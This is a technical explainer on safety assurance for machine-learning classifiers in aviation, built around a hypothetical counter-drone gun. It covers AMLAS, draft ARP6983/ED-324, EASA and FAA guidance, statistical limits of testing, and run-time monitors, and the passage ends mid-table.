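AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, is a method for building the missing part of the argument, a safety case for the learned component. It has six stages, from defining what the component must do to installing it in the larger system. At each stage, engineers produce evidence and fit it into a ready-made argument pattern, and the completed patterns make up the safety case. If a test fails, the engineers may go back and collect more data or rewrite a requirement.

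In the first stage, engineers decide what the component contributes to each hazard and write safety requirements for it without naming any particular technology. They have to consider the rest of the system, including the people. A separate conventional sensor or the operator might justify a lighter requirement for the gun's classifier, but Hawkins and colleagues want engineers to allow for the operator's *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

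In the second stage, engineers turn these requirements into properties they can measure on the model. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that must recognize pedestrians at a crossing. "Identify pedestrians in their correct position" becomes a requirement to place them within five pixels of their true position in the image and to detect their presence with an accuracy of at least 0.93. These are *performance* requirements. The model must also have *robustness* requirements, which concern inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. For example, the car's model must work in all the lighting conditions it will encounter and recognize people in any pose.

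For the gun, the limit of 1 in 10,000 would be a performance requirement. A robustness requirement might be that the limit still holds with rain on the camera lens. Overall accuracy would be a poor substitute for either, because it counts mistaking a helicopter for a bird the same as mistaking it for a drone, and only the second error could make the gun fire. Domain experts then review the requirements, or engineers simulate a system that meets them to check whether it behaves safely.

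Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people want from the component and what they manage to specify, and doubt that anyone can write a complete set of requirements for an open environment. Their argument pattern also assumes that the safety requirements passed down from the larger system are correct. If the gun's engineers forget ultralights in their hazard analysis, careful work on the classifier may never correct the omission.

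### Requirements for the data

Since the model learns its behavior from examples, the third stage sets requirements for the examples. Hawkins and colleagues ask for four qualities:

| Quality | What engineers must show | Possible requirement for the gun (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data match the place and equipment of intended use | Every recording comes from the gun's own type of radar and camera, at a comparable mounting height |
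| Completeness | The data cover the ways in which conditions vary | Recordings include all listed aircraft types, with transponders both on and off |
| Accuracy | Labels and measurements are correct | Two people label each recording separately, and a third settles disagreements |
| Balance | Important cases are common enough | At least 500 recordings show ultralights |

Balance matters because a model can have high overall accuracy and still fail completely on a rare class. If only 60 of the gun's 40,000 training recordings show ultralights, a model that gets all 60 wrong loses just 0.15 percentage points of accuracy on that set. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model for predicting acute kidney failure that was trained on data in which 93.6% of the patients were male. Accurate labels also take more work than they might seem to. In another study they cite, errors fell by 30% when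 eye specialists discussed their disagreements and agreed on labels instead of taking a majority vote.

Completeness is harder because each added condition multiplies the number of combinations the data must cover. Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 combinations for a model that recognizes 43 road signs in seven kinds of weather, at seven times of day and with eight levels of obstruction. For the gun, 12 types of crewed aircraft, four visibility bands, four times of day, five distances and two transponder states give 1,920 combinations. Even 10,000 recordings of crewed aircraft would average about five for each. The data will usually have gaps, and engineers must explain why each is acceptable.

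In the gun's case, such a table would expose the transponder error, because all 960 combinations with the transponder off would be empty. But the engineers would have to think of including transponder status in the table. Following AMLAS helps because engineers write down their assumptions about the environment and log how they collected the data. A helicopter pilot could then review these records and correct mistakes.

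The table also forces engineers to define the operating envelope. EASA splits this into an *operational domain* for the whole system and a more detailed *operational design domain* for the part that contains the learned model. In its *Concept Paper* Issue 02 (2024), EASA asks engineers to record how conditions depend on one another, since separate limits can be misleading. The gun's classifier might recognize aircraft out to 2 kilometers in daylight but only 1 kilometer at dusk. A manual that listed "2 kilometers" and "day or dusk" as separate limits would permit use at 2 kilometers at dusk, where the classifier fails.

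EASA leaves much of the detail to developers. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a framework for defining both domains because developers have no further guidance on them.

### Checking the training and the trained model

Before training starts, engineers following AMLAS divide their recordings into three sets. They fit the model with *development data* and compare candidate models on *internal test data*. A separate team looks for realistic cases that might make the model fail, and keeps this *verification data* hidden until the developers consider the model ready. The gun's engineers have two sets, 40,000 recordings for training and 6,000 for testing. If they have used the 6,000 to choose between models, they need a third set for verification.

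Statistics shows why. Suppose engineers have N candidate models, chosen without looking at the test data, and test them all on the same n recordings, drawn independently from the conditions of use. With probability at least 95%, no model's true error rate exceeds its measured rate by more than

√((ln N + ln 20) / 2n).

For one model and 6,000 recordings, the margin is about 1.6 percentage points. For 1,000 models, it is about 2.9 points, because one of them is more likely to do well by luck. If the engineers also redesign models after seeing the results, 2.9 points may be too small.

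Applying the same formula to the training data cannot replace the separate test, because training in effect chooses among all the models that the parameters can express. With a million parameters of eight bits each, N is 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. For 40,000 recordings, the margin is about 830 percentage points, which is meaningless because no error rate can exceed 100%. Mathematicians have found tighter limits for some networks, but the usual ones still assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, which is not true of helicopters returning to the base with their transponders off.

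The fourth stage of AMLAS covers training. Developers log the model type, settings and software tools, along with the reasons for their choices. They have to guard against *overfitting*, in which a model learns accidental details of its training examples and does badly on new ones. They also have to choose between models with different weaknesses. Two classifiers may both meet the gun's minimum requirements, but one may be better at classifying helicopters and the other light aircraft, so someone who knows the base's air traffic should take part in the decision.

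In the fifth stage, the separate team verifies each safety requirement by testing, mathematical proof or both. A component can pass tests at regular intervals and still be unsafe. Hawkins and colleagues describe a network that predicts a car's stopping distance and behaves safely across a range of weather conditions, except at three points. The testers need more data around those points to find where the network becomes unsafe.

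Proof works best when the inputs have a clear meaning. Researchers have proved useful properties of a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, whose inputs are quantities such as distance and speed. For camera images, a typical proof shows that the label of one picture stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount, such as 0.06. Hawkins and colleagues point out that this is little evidence of how the network will perform in rain. For the gun, such a proof would also cover only the pictures that someone checked, but the operator needs to know whether the network will label the next one correctly.

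### Checking that the gun runs the model that engineers tested

Engineers usually train a model on powerful computers and then convert it to run on smaller ones. They may round its parameters, say from 32 bits each to eight, so that it runs faster. Rounding can move a score across a limit. A helicopter that scored 0.94 during verification might score 0.96 in the gun, and the fire-control computer would no longer withhold its signal.

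EASA therefore describes learning assurance as a W-shaped process. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The W repeats this shape because engineers first train and verify a model, then convert it to the version that will run in service and verify that too. For the gun, they could run the same recordings through both versions and compare the scores, paying most attention to those near 0.95. The software that prepares the radar and camera data also has to match across the two versions, because a classifier trained on sharp images may behave differently if the gun shrinks each image first.

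The sixth stage of AMLAS covers installation. Engineers test the component in the complete system, preferably on the real hardware, using scenarios that could occur in service. They can also run it alongside an existing system without giving it control. They list the errors they expect from the model and design the rest of the system to tolerate them. They also plan how to check during use that their assumptions still hold.

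Hawkins and colleagues give an example of tolerating errors that needs caution. A car's pedestrian detector is meant to be right in 80% of images, and because it will be wrong in some frames, the car goes by the majority of several consecutive ones. If the detector had an independent 80% chance of being right in each of five frames, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so the errors are unlikely to be independent. If the gun's classifier mistakes an ultralight for a drone because it has seen hardly any ultralights, it will probably make the same mistake in all five frames, and the vote will not correct it.

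AMLAS dates from 2021, and Hawkins and colleagues planned to validate that first version through case studies. Its most useful product is probably the record of which claims rest on evidence and which on assumption. A completed AMLAS argument does not itself establish that a model is safe enough, because the larger system's safety process has to set the acceptable level of risk.

### The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard

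The joint committee is writing a process for civil aviation, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, the committee's earlier statement of concerns, examined why engineers could not rely on the existing standards to assure AI. The new standard is meant to fill that gap without replacing the existing ones. The 2025 briefing describes Draft 7, which covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic management.

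Under the draft, engineers first assess the hazards as they would for any aircraft. If the learned part needs a level above C, they cannot use the process. Otherwise, they define a *machine learning constituent*, which consists of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them, and assess it as a single unit. For the gun, the constituent would include the step that shrinks the camera image, so nobody could verify the network while overlooking its inputs.

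Next, engineers write system-level requirements for the constituent's performance, data quality and development process. They then take the constituent through a life cycle much like York's, from data to training, verification and implementation. The effect a failure would have on the system determines how many objectives they must meet and which documents they must produce. DO-178C still applies to the ordinary software around the constituent, and the equivalent standard still applies to electronic hardware.

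In the briefing, SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. They also call safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The two statements can be reconciled if "correct" means that the model stays within its permitted error rate. The gun's classifier could then be correct and still label a particular helicopter a drone. Readers used to conventional software might expect much more of a "correct" model, so a safety case should state the permitted errors wherever it uses the word.

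Defining safety as performance at a threshold is also too narrow for the gun, because the effect of an error depends on what the fire-control computer and the operator do next. Hawkins and colleagues handle this better by tying each performance measure to a particular hazard.

The standard, ED-324, is running late. An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026 after a second SAE ballot. At the end of July 2026, EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft due that June. A second edition is supposed to cover more techniques, including *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. EUROCAE plans to report on the gaps in that area in June 2027.

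### What the regulators accept so far

EASA's Issue 02 covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them under their oversight (Level 2). The gun's advisory arrangement resembles Level 1, because the operator decides whether to fire and pulls the trigger. The veto arrangement, in which the gun fires unless the operator presses a button within six seconds, is Level 2 at best, and only if that is enough time for him to oversee and override each shot.

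The guidance is not binding, but EASA can apply parts of it to individual certification projects. It limits how critical a learned component may be. For supervised learning, in which each training example has a label, EASA will initially accept nothing above level C. For unsupervised learning, in which the examples have no labels, it will accept only level D, partly because methods for proving limits on errors with new data are less mature. In air traffic management, EASA is stricter than SAE and EUROCAE. Draft 7 allows learned components up to software assurance level 2, on a scale where 1 is the most demanding, but EASA excludes levels 1 and 2.

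The next version of the guidance, Proposed Issue 03, is out for comment. It adds more techniques and "advanced automation" (Level 3), including operations with no human present (EASA, 2026, *EASA releases latest issue of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence for comment*).

EASA has also begun to turn its guidance into rules. It describes Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 as detailed specifications that respond to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and that EASA plans a second for 2026.

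The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles and planned work, but developers cannot certify a system by following it. Its most useful contribution here is the distinction between "learned" AI, which stays fixed during operation, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The FAA wants methods for assuring both and favors introducing AI gradually, beginning where the risk is low.

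| Document | Status | Kinds of learning covered | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARP6983/ED-324, Draft 7 | Unpublished draft at the end of July 2026 | Supervised | Excluded |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Non-binding guidance, March 2024 | Supervised and unsupervised | Excluded |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published 3 June 2026, comments due by 12 August | Adds reinforcement learning | Not mentioned in EASA's announcement |
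| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules, 10 November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised | Not mentioned in EASA's summary |
| FAA roadmap | Plan, 2024 | AI in general | Recognized as a separate problem |

Accepting reinforcement learning would not require accepting learning in service. Engineers can train a model by trial and error in a simulator, freeze it, and verify it like any other frozen model. But if the gun updated its classifier after each night's attacks, the crew would soon be using a model that nobody had verified.

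### What a weapons program can borrow

EASA's remit is civil aviation, and the Artificial Intelligence Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so the gun's makers would be drawing on civil guidance voluntarily. Some of the civil work is similar to theirs. EASA's guidance extends to systems that monitor birds and detect drones around airports. An airport might use almost the same classifier to alert its security staff, but a mistake there would be much less serious.

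The data requirements, the hidden verification set, the collection log and the comparison between the trained and installed models would all be useful for the gun. The buyer should write them into the contract as deliverables, since the developer could not easily reconstruct a missing log later. Demanding "compliance with ARP6983" would be unwise while its text may still change. The contract can name a specific draft, or AMLAS, and list the evidence the buyer wants.

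The limits on criticality are harder to satisfy. The gun's main hazard is catastrophic, and neither Draft 7 nor Issue 02 allows a learned component at level A. ARP4754B might offer a solution when two independent parts guard against the same failure. Engineers may develop one to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B. Only the first option, with the classifier at level C, would meet the limit, and it would need a conventional part that can prevent the accident when the classifier is wrong. A function that blocks shots at aircraft on the control tower's flight list would not be enough, because an ultralight may not be on the list. If the program uses the civil methods without such a part, it is applying them to a hazard they exclude.

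Civil developers also benefit from fairly orderly air traffic. Aircraft follow published routes and procedures, and near busy airports they usually carry transponders and talk to controllers. Engineers can record this traffic for months and expect the next month's to look similar. At a military base, helicopters may fly low and without transponders to avoid attack, and the traffic may change overnight when a new unit arrives. The gun's engineers therefore need data from the places where the army will use the gun, and they need to narrow the envelope wherever they lack that data.

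An enemy creates a more serious difficulty, because error rates measured on ordinary traffic do not predict errors that someone causes deliberately. If the classifier mistakes one unusual drone shape for a bird, the test results may hardly change, but an enemy who discovers the shape can build all his drones that way. He could also transmit false transponder replies so that the classifier mistakes drones for crewed aircraft. If engineers make the classifier ignore transponder replies, helicopters lose some of their protection. Draft 7 leaves out information security and human factors, on which EUROCAE is preparing separate reports. EASA's guidance covers both but was written for civil aviation.

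When an airport's drone detector is unsure, it can alert a person, and the airport can stop flights for a while. If a counter-drone gun holds its fire whenever its classifier is unsure, helicopter crews are safer, but a drone may kill people on the base. Before the engineers choose a model, the program has to set requirements for both errors, firing on a helicopter and failing to fire on a drone, and decide how to trade one against the other.

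## Working out what test results can and cannot show

The hypothetical gun's classifier must give a drone score above 0.95 to no more than 1 in 10,000 crewed aircraft. Suppose that 2,000 of the 6,000 test recordings show crewed aircraft (an invented figure, like all those for the gun) and that none of them scores above 0.95. The measured error rate is zero, but the true rate could still be too high. A classifier that errs on 1 crewed aircraft in 5,000 would have a 67% chance of making no errors on 2,000 recordings.

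### How many successes are enough

Let p be the probability that the classifier fails on one trial. It succeeds on one trial with probability 1 − p, and on n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, engineers need enough trials that a classifier as bad as p would pass them all at most 1 time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p this is very close to 3/p, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

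If the engineers decide beforehand to tolerate one failure, they must add the probability of exactly one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The answer is then about 4.7/p, so a single failure raises the number of trials by nearly 60%.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failure | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
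| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

The gun's 2,000 successes support a claim of about 1 in 670. The requirement needs 15 times as many recordings of crewed aircraft.

Before testing starts, engineers have to set the number of trials and how many failures they will allow. If they plan 30,000 trials, see one failure and only then add another 17,000, a classifier whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to nearly 8%. If they retrain the model to correct the failure, they have to start the count again from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different model.

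Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* that the 95% means a system worse than the claim would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that this classifier has a 95% chance of meeting the claim, because that chance also depends on how likely the classifier was to be good before anyone tested it.

### Recordings that are not separate trials

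Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the trials are independent. Near-identical recordings of one helicopter are not independent, and neither are the consecutive frames in a majority vote. Suppose the 2,000 recordings come from 100 flights, and all 20 recordings of each flight succeed or fail together. The engineers then have only 100 independent trials, and the bound is about 3%, or 300 times the permitted rate.

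*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models tests whose results can depend on one another. It adds a second number, λ, the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. When tests are independent, λ equals p, the probability that any one test fails. Under the paper's formula, a λ of 0.9 makes the required number of successes about ten times as large, so the gun would need 300,000 recordings instead of 30,000. If λ is 1, either every test in a run succeeds or every test fails. A system that fails 1 time in 10,000 would then pass every test with probability 0.9999, however many tests the engineers run.

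Salako and Zhao also found that more successes can eventually reduce confidence. In their examples, an assessor allows a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated. The assessor's confidence rises at first as successes accumulate but, under the most pessimistic assumptions that fit this belief, later falls toward zero. A very long run without failures starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or that the checker is missing wrong answers.

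Simulated runs have the same weakness. An engineer can generate a million simulated helicopters overnight, but if the simulator draws every rotor too sharply, every trial contains that error, even when the weather and flight path vary between runs.

The bound also does not cover inputs that an enemy picks because the classifier fails on them. Testers can search for such inputs, but the failures they find depend on how well they search, so the formula no longer applies.

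The 95% accounts only for chance in the selection of tests, so none of these problems changes it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), treat doubt about the assumptions separately from statistical doubt. They want assessors to list the reasons an assumption might be wrong and answer each one. For the gun, that list should include the possibility that all the recordings of a flight may fail together.

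### The same classifier in different light

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. A frozen model can therefore make more errors in service than in testing simply because the unit uses it differently from the testers.

Suppose the gun's classifier mislabels 0.1% of all objects in normal light and 5% when the sun is low and shines into the camera. The engineers collected 95% of their test recordings in normal light. The base then moves the gun to its western edge, where many of the drones arrive at sunset:

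| | Share in normal light | Share in low sun | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test recordings | 95% | 5% | 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.345% |
| Use at the western edge | 60% | 40% | 0.60 × 0.1% + 0.40 × 5% = 2.06% |

The crew now sees about six times as many errors, though the component and its error rate in each kind of light have not changed. If the engineers reported both rates to the base, anyone there could have calculated the effect of the move in advance, which would not have been possible from the 0.345% average alone.

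This calculation works only while the rates for normal light and low sun stay the same. A new location can also change those rates by introducing untested backgrounds and viewing angles.

### How far accuracy can fall in a new place

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured such a change in automatic target recognition, using images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which can show the ground in any weather. The main images came from *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a data set of 40 civilian vehicle types in several kinds of terrain. A neural network learned from 19,584 images taken on sandstone and bare soil. Shaya then tested it on 77,791 images from a factory area, a city and woodland, and repeated the experiment with only the vehicle visible and with only the background visible. The results are averages of three training runs:

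| What the network saw in training and testing | Accuracy on held-out images from the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. In familiar scenes, a network could often identify the vehicle from the background alone, because backgrounds differed between vehicle types. In new scenes the background was misleading, and hiding it raised accuracy by eight percentage points. The gun's classifier had much the same flaw, because it had learned to rely on transponders.

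The problem also affects MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that has been the main benchmark for more than 25 years. Shaya's network scored 99.1% on the whole images. It still scored 73.3% when the middle of every image was blanked out, leaving only a thin frame of ground. Guessing would score 10%. Researchers had warned about MSTAR's backgrounds since 2004.

Changing the radar's downward viewing angle also greatly reduced accuracy. Networks trained on a single angle scored between 83% and 89% on held-out images at that angle. With the amount of training data fixed, average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away.

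Giving the network images from a new angle for only some vehicle types made it less accurate on the rest. In one test at a 45-degree gap, Shaya gave it such images for 30 of the 40 types. Accuracy on the other ten was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had such images. The network labelled 89.5% of the images of those ten types as one of the 30 it had seen from that angle. Shaya calls these identifications "confident", but the results include only the label the network chose, not the score it gave that label.

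A fielded system would not necessarily do this badly, because its developers would probably train it on more varied terrain, and Shaya deliberately moved from simple scenes to cluttered ones. The starting figure of 96.8% may also be inflated, because the held-out images came from the same collection as the training images and may have included near-duplicates. But the sharp drop does not seem unique to Shaya's network. Shaya reports that comparable networks in the data set's official results scored between 12.9% and 33.6% on the same change of scene.

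A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, scoring 16.8% in the new scenes. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026) evaluates its successor on twelve benchmarks but states that they do not establish robustness to a different sensor, resolution or viewing geometry. A program also cannot rely on a model's own outputs to reveal a decline. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that some accuracy estimates based on those outputs are too optimistic when conditions change.

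### Getting more out of each test

An *operational profile* describes the conditions a system will meet and how often each will occur. For the gun, it would give the share of traffic by aircraft type, distance, light, weather and transponder state. If engineers draw their test cases in these proportions, the measured error rate is an estimate of the rate in service.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine the profile with tests of robustness. They estimate how often a classifier errs in small regions around particular inputs, then weight those estimates by how often such inputs should occur to get the probability of misclassifying a random input. Their method uses more information than a count of right and wrong answers, but it assumes that the profile is correct and that all inputs in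 a small region should have the same label. The gun's profile could be out of date after one change in the enemy's tactics.

*Stratified testing* protects against some of those changes by testing each condition separately. If the gun's engineers run 3,000 trials in the original mix, only 150 of them are in low sun, and 150 successes show only that the error rate there is below 2%. If they instead run 1,500 trials in each kind of light and all succeed, they can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.25% in both normal light and low sun, and therefore in any mixture of the two. They give up the stronger claim that the rate is below 0.1% in the original mix. Stratified testing covers only the conditions that the engineers thought to separate.

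Simulation can supply rare or dangerous cases, such as a helicopter crossing the line of fire in fog. The simulation normally needs *accreditation* first, an official decision that it is good enough for a stated purpose. The gun's engineers could fly a helicopter past the real sensors 200 times, recreate the flights in the simulator and compare the classifier's scores. Close agreement in clear weather would justify more simulated flights in clear weather, but not in fog. The simulator must also reproduce whatever the classifier relies on, which may be the background rather than the helicopter.

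Faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this as progress. They add that the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment works properly and whether the automatic check of each answer is right.

### Using what engineers already believe

Bayesian methods can reduce the number of tests needed by taking earlier evidence into account. Zhao and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that it is at least as safe as a human driver.

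Suppose instead that an assessor is already 90% confident, before any road tests, that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. The odds in the car's favor are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so testing only has to roughly double them. Zhao and colleagues calculate that 69 million miles are enough, even in the most pessimistic case consistent with that belief. An assessor who starts only 10% confident has to raise the odds 171-fold and needs 476 million miles, more than the standard formula requires.

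The reduction in required test miles depends on a belief that somebody has to justify, and a failure can eliminate it. For a stricter limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the same 90% belief reduces the requirement to about 190 million miles if nobody dies. After a single death, the requirement is 3.88 billion miles, about 20 times as many, because the worst-case calculation assumes that a car that met the goal would have been almost perfect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) likewise finds that confidence can be very sensitive to each additional failure.

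Test results from one place may be weak evidence of safety in another. Zhao and colleagues suppose that a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death and that its maker wants to use it in a second. If the assessor is 99% confident that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it needs 170 million, more than the first city required. The assessor strongly believes that the car is safe in the first city, but can extend that belief to the second only through a doubtful comparison. An army that moves the gun to a new base faces the same difficulty.

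Zhao and colleagues suggest that a strong initial belief might come from a simple conventional safety system that engineers can verify in the usual way. It is hard to see what would justify 90% initial confidence for the gun's classifier alone. The engineers cannot use the 6,000 test recordings to justify it if they also want to count those recordings as the test.

### Why testing cannot prove extreme reliability

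Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long it would take to test software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this limit would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. Testers would expect to wait over a million years to see one failure on a single machine, or 114 years with 10,000 machines.

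One proposed solution is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, cited by Butler and Finelli, 27 versions of a program were run on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Confirming that versions of ultra-reliable software fail independently would take as much testing as the original problem.

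Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. An observer with no prior belief who has watched a system run for t hours without failure should expect an even chance that it will fail in the next t hours. Justifying an even chance of surviving a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of operation without failure. A good record with a development method is not much help either. If all ten past projects using the method succeeded, their formula gives the next one only an 11 in 12 chance of success.

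In their later paper, Littlewood and Strigini argue that without probabilities, nobody can say which practices lead to fewer accidents. They therefore disagree with two lessons that people have drawn from these results. Some practitioners reject probabilities for design faults altogether, as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. Others cite the results to defend certifying software by how developers made it, without any reliability figure. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a universal limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands, on the reliability that anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that engineers can collect about it.

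Ashmore (2014), writing from Dstl, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may then miss chances to reduce risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the international standard on the safety of electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at the standard's most demanding level, while acknowledging that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

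The gun's limit of 1 in 10,000 is far less demanding than the targets in these papers. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. The classifier partly fits this exception, since it could process 30,000 recordings in 50 minutes at a tenth of a second each. But if 40 crewed aircraft pass the sensors each day, collecting recordings of 30,000 separate flights would take about two years, and collecting the 3 million needed for a claim of 1 in 1,000,000 would take over 200 years.

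Recording at ten bases would cut the two years to about ten weeks, if the traffic there resembles the traffic where the gun will stand. Otherwise, the program can wait, add protection that does not depend on the classifier, or ask the approving official to accept the weaker claim that its tests support. Littlewood and Strigini consider a looser requirement legitimate, at least early in a system's life, if those responsible openly treat it as a decision about acceptable risk.

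## Limiting a learned component with independent checks while it runs

A *run-time monitor* may be able to stop a bad shot, whereas more testing can only show how often the gun's classifier is wrong. The monitor is a separately verified function that checks a component during operation and can block or replace its output. Engineers call this method *run-time assurance*. The monitor could also serve as the conventional level A part that the gun would need under the civil limits on criticality.

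Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to the simplex architecture, a 1998 proposal from outside machine learning. A later paper on the architecture proposed using a simple, thoroughly assured controller to protect a complicated one that performs better.

### From a proposed shot to a permitted one

The main standard for the method is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), from the American standards body ASTM. ASTM wrote it for uncrewed aircraft but says it may also suit crewed aircraft and aviation ground systems. It applies to any "complex function" that developers have not assured by accepted aviation methods, which includes most learned components. ASTM still listed this edition as active in March 2026.

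In the hypothetical gun, the complex function is the classifier together with the software that picks targets from its scores. When it proposes a shot, four conventional parts handle the proposal:

1. The *input manager* checks the data. It rejects impossible values, such as a barrel angle of 400 degrees, and values that do not fit together, such as a radar track that jumps 500 meters between readings.
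2. The *safety monitor* compares the proposed shot with limits that engineers set in advance. One limit might be that the barrel must point outside a no-fire sector around the helicopter landing area.
3. The *switch* passes the firing signal on if the shot is within the limits. Otherwise it connects the fallback.
4. The fallback, which ASTM calls the *recovery function*, keeps the system safe. For the gun, it withholds the firing signal and disconnects the circuit.

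The monitor has to act before the gun reaches a limit. Suppose the barrel turns at up to 40 degrees per second and the monitor needs 0.1 seconds to stop a shot (invented figures, like all those for the gun). The barrel can move 4 degrees in that time, so the monitor must block any shot within 4 degrees of the no-fire sector. ASTM calls this line the trigger threshold. When the gun crosses it, the fallback takes over and may later return control to the complex function. If the gun crosses the limit itself, the run-time assurance has failed.

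A monitor helps only where it can detect the problem and where some fallback works. Let D_M be the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehavior, and D_R the set in which at least one fallback can keep the system safe. The *coverage* of the whole arrangement is the overlap of the two:

D_RTA = D_M ∩ D_R

ASTM requires designers to work out this set and ensure that nobody uses the system outside it. If the designers find a gap, Nagarajan and colleagues would have them either develop another monitor or fallback, or prohibit operation there.

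The monitor and fallback also need the same level of assurance as the function they limit. For the gun that means level A, which is realistic for a no-fire sector because comparing two angles takes a few lines of code. The evidence for the classifier can then be weaker, at least for the hazards the monitor covers. ASTM warns designers not to use this as an excuse for a poor complex function, and a gun whose monitor constantly blocked bad shots would be of little use to the base.

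### Checkpoints before the weapon acts

In its 2021 guide to unmanned systems, the US Department of Defense recommends run-time assurance as one form of "deterministic checkpoint", where an operator or software checks an autonomous function's next action before the function carries it out. The guide cites the 2017 edition of F3269 because ASTM published the current 2021 edition three months after the guide came out. A contract should therefore name the 2021 edition.

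In the sequence the Department describes for software, the checkpoint gives the function its task, compares the resulting plan with the limits, and authorizes the plan if it passes. In a weapon that needs human approval, the checkpoint instead sends the plan and the comparison results to the operator, who decides whether to authorize it. The gun needs this check before the first shell and continuous monitoring during a burst, since an aircraft may appear after the burst has started.

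The Department values these checkpoints because engineers can verify and validate them. But "deterministic" describes software better than people, since an operator may judge the same picture differently on different nights.

For autonomous functions that affect safety, the Department recommends human authorization or oversight and limits on duration, space and control of the machine's motion, as appropriate to the risk. Where human control is not feasible, it wants programs to consider checkpoints that enforce those limits:

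| Limit on | Possible rule for the gun (hypothetical) |
|---|---|
| Duration | The operator's consent expires after 6 seconds, and no burst lasts more than 1 second |
| Space | The gun does not fire into the sector around the helicopter landing area |
| Motion | The barrel turns no faster than 40 degrees per second while the firing circuit is connected |

The Department also wants firing to require at least two independent messages in the proper sequence, each from a separate action. Engineers can verify these rules without knowing how the classifier works, because none of them depends on what the target is.

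### How much room an aircraft needs

A fixed no-fire sector protects a helicopter only while it is inside that sector, so the monitor must also enforce a moving no-fire zone around each known aircraft. The zone has to allow for delays, because a shell cannot be stopped once fired.

Suppose a helicopter is flying toward the line of fire at 100 meters per second:

| Cause of delay | Time | Distance the helicopter covers |
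|---|---|---|
| Sensors measure its position | 0.5 s | 50 m |
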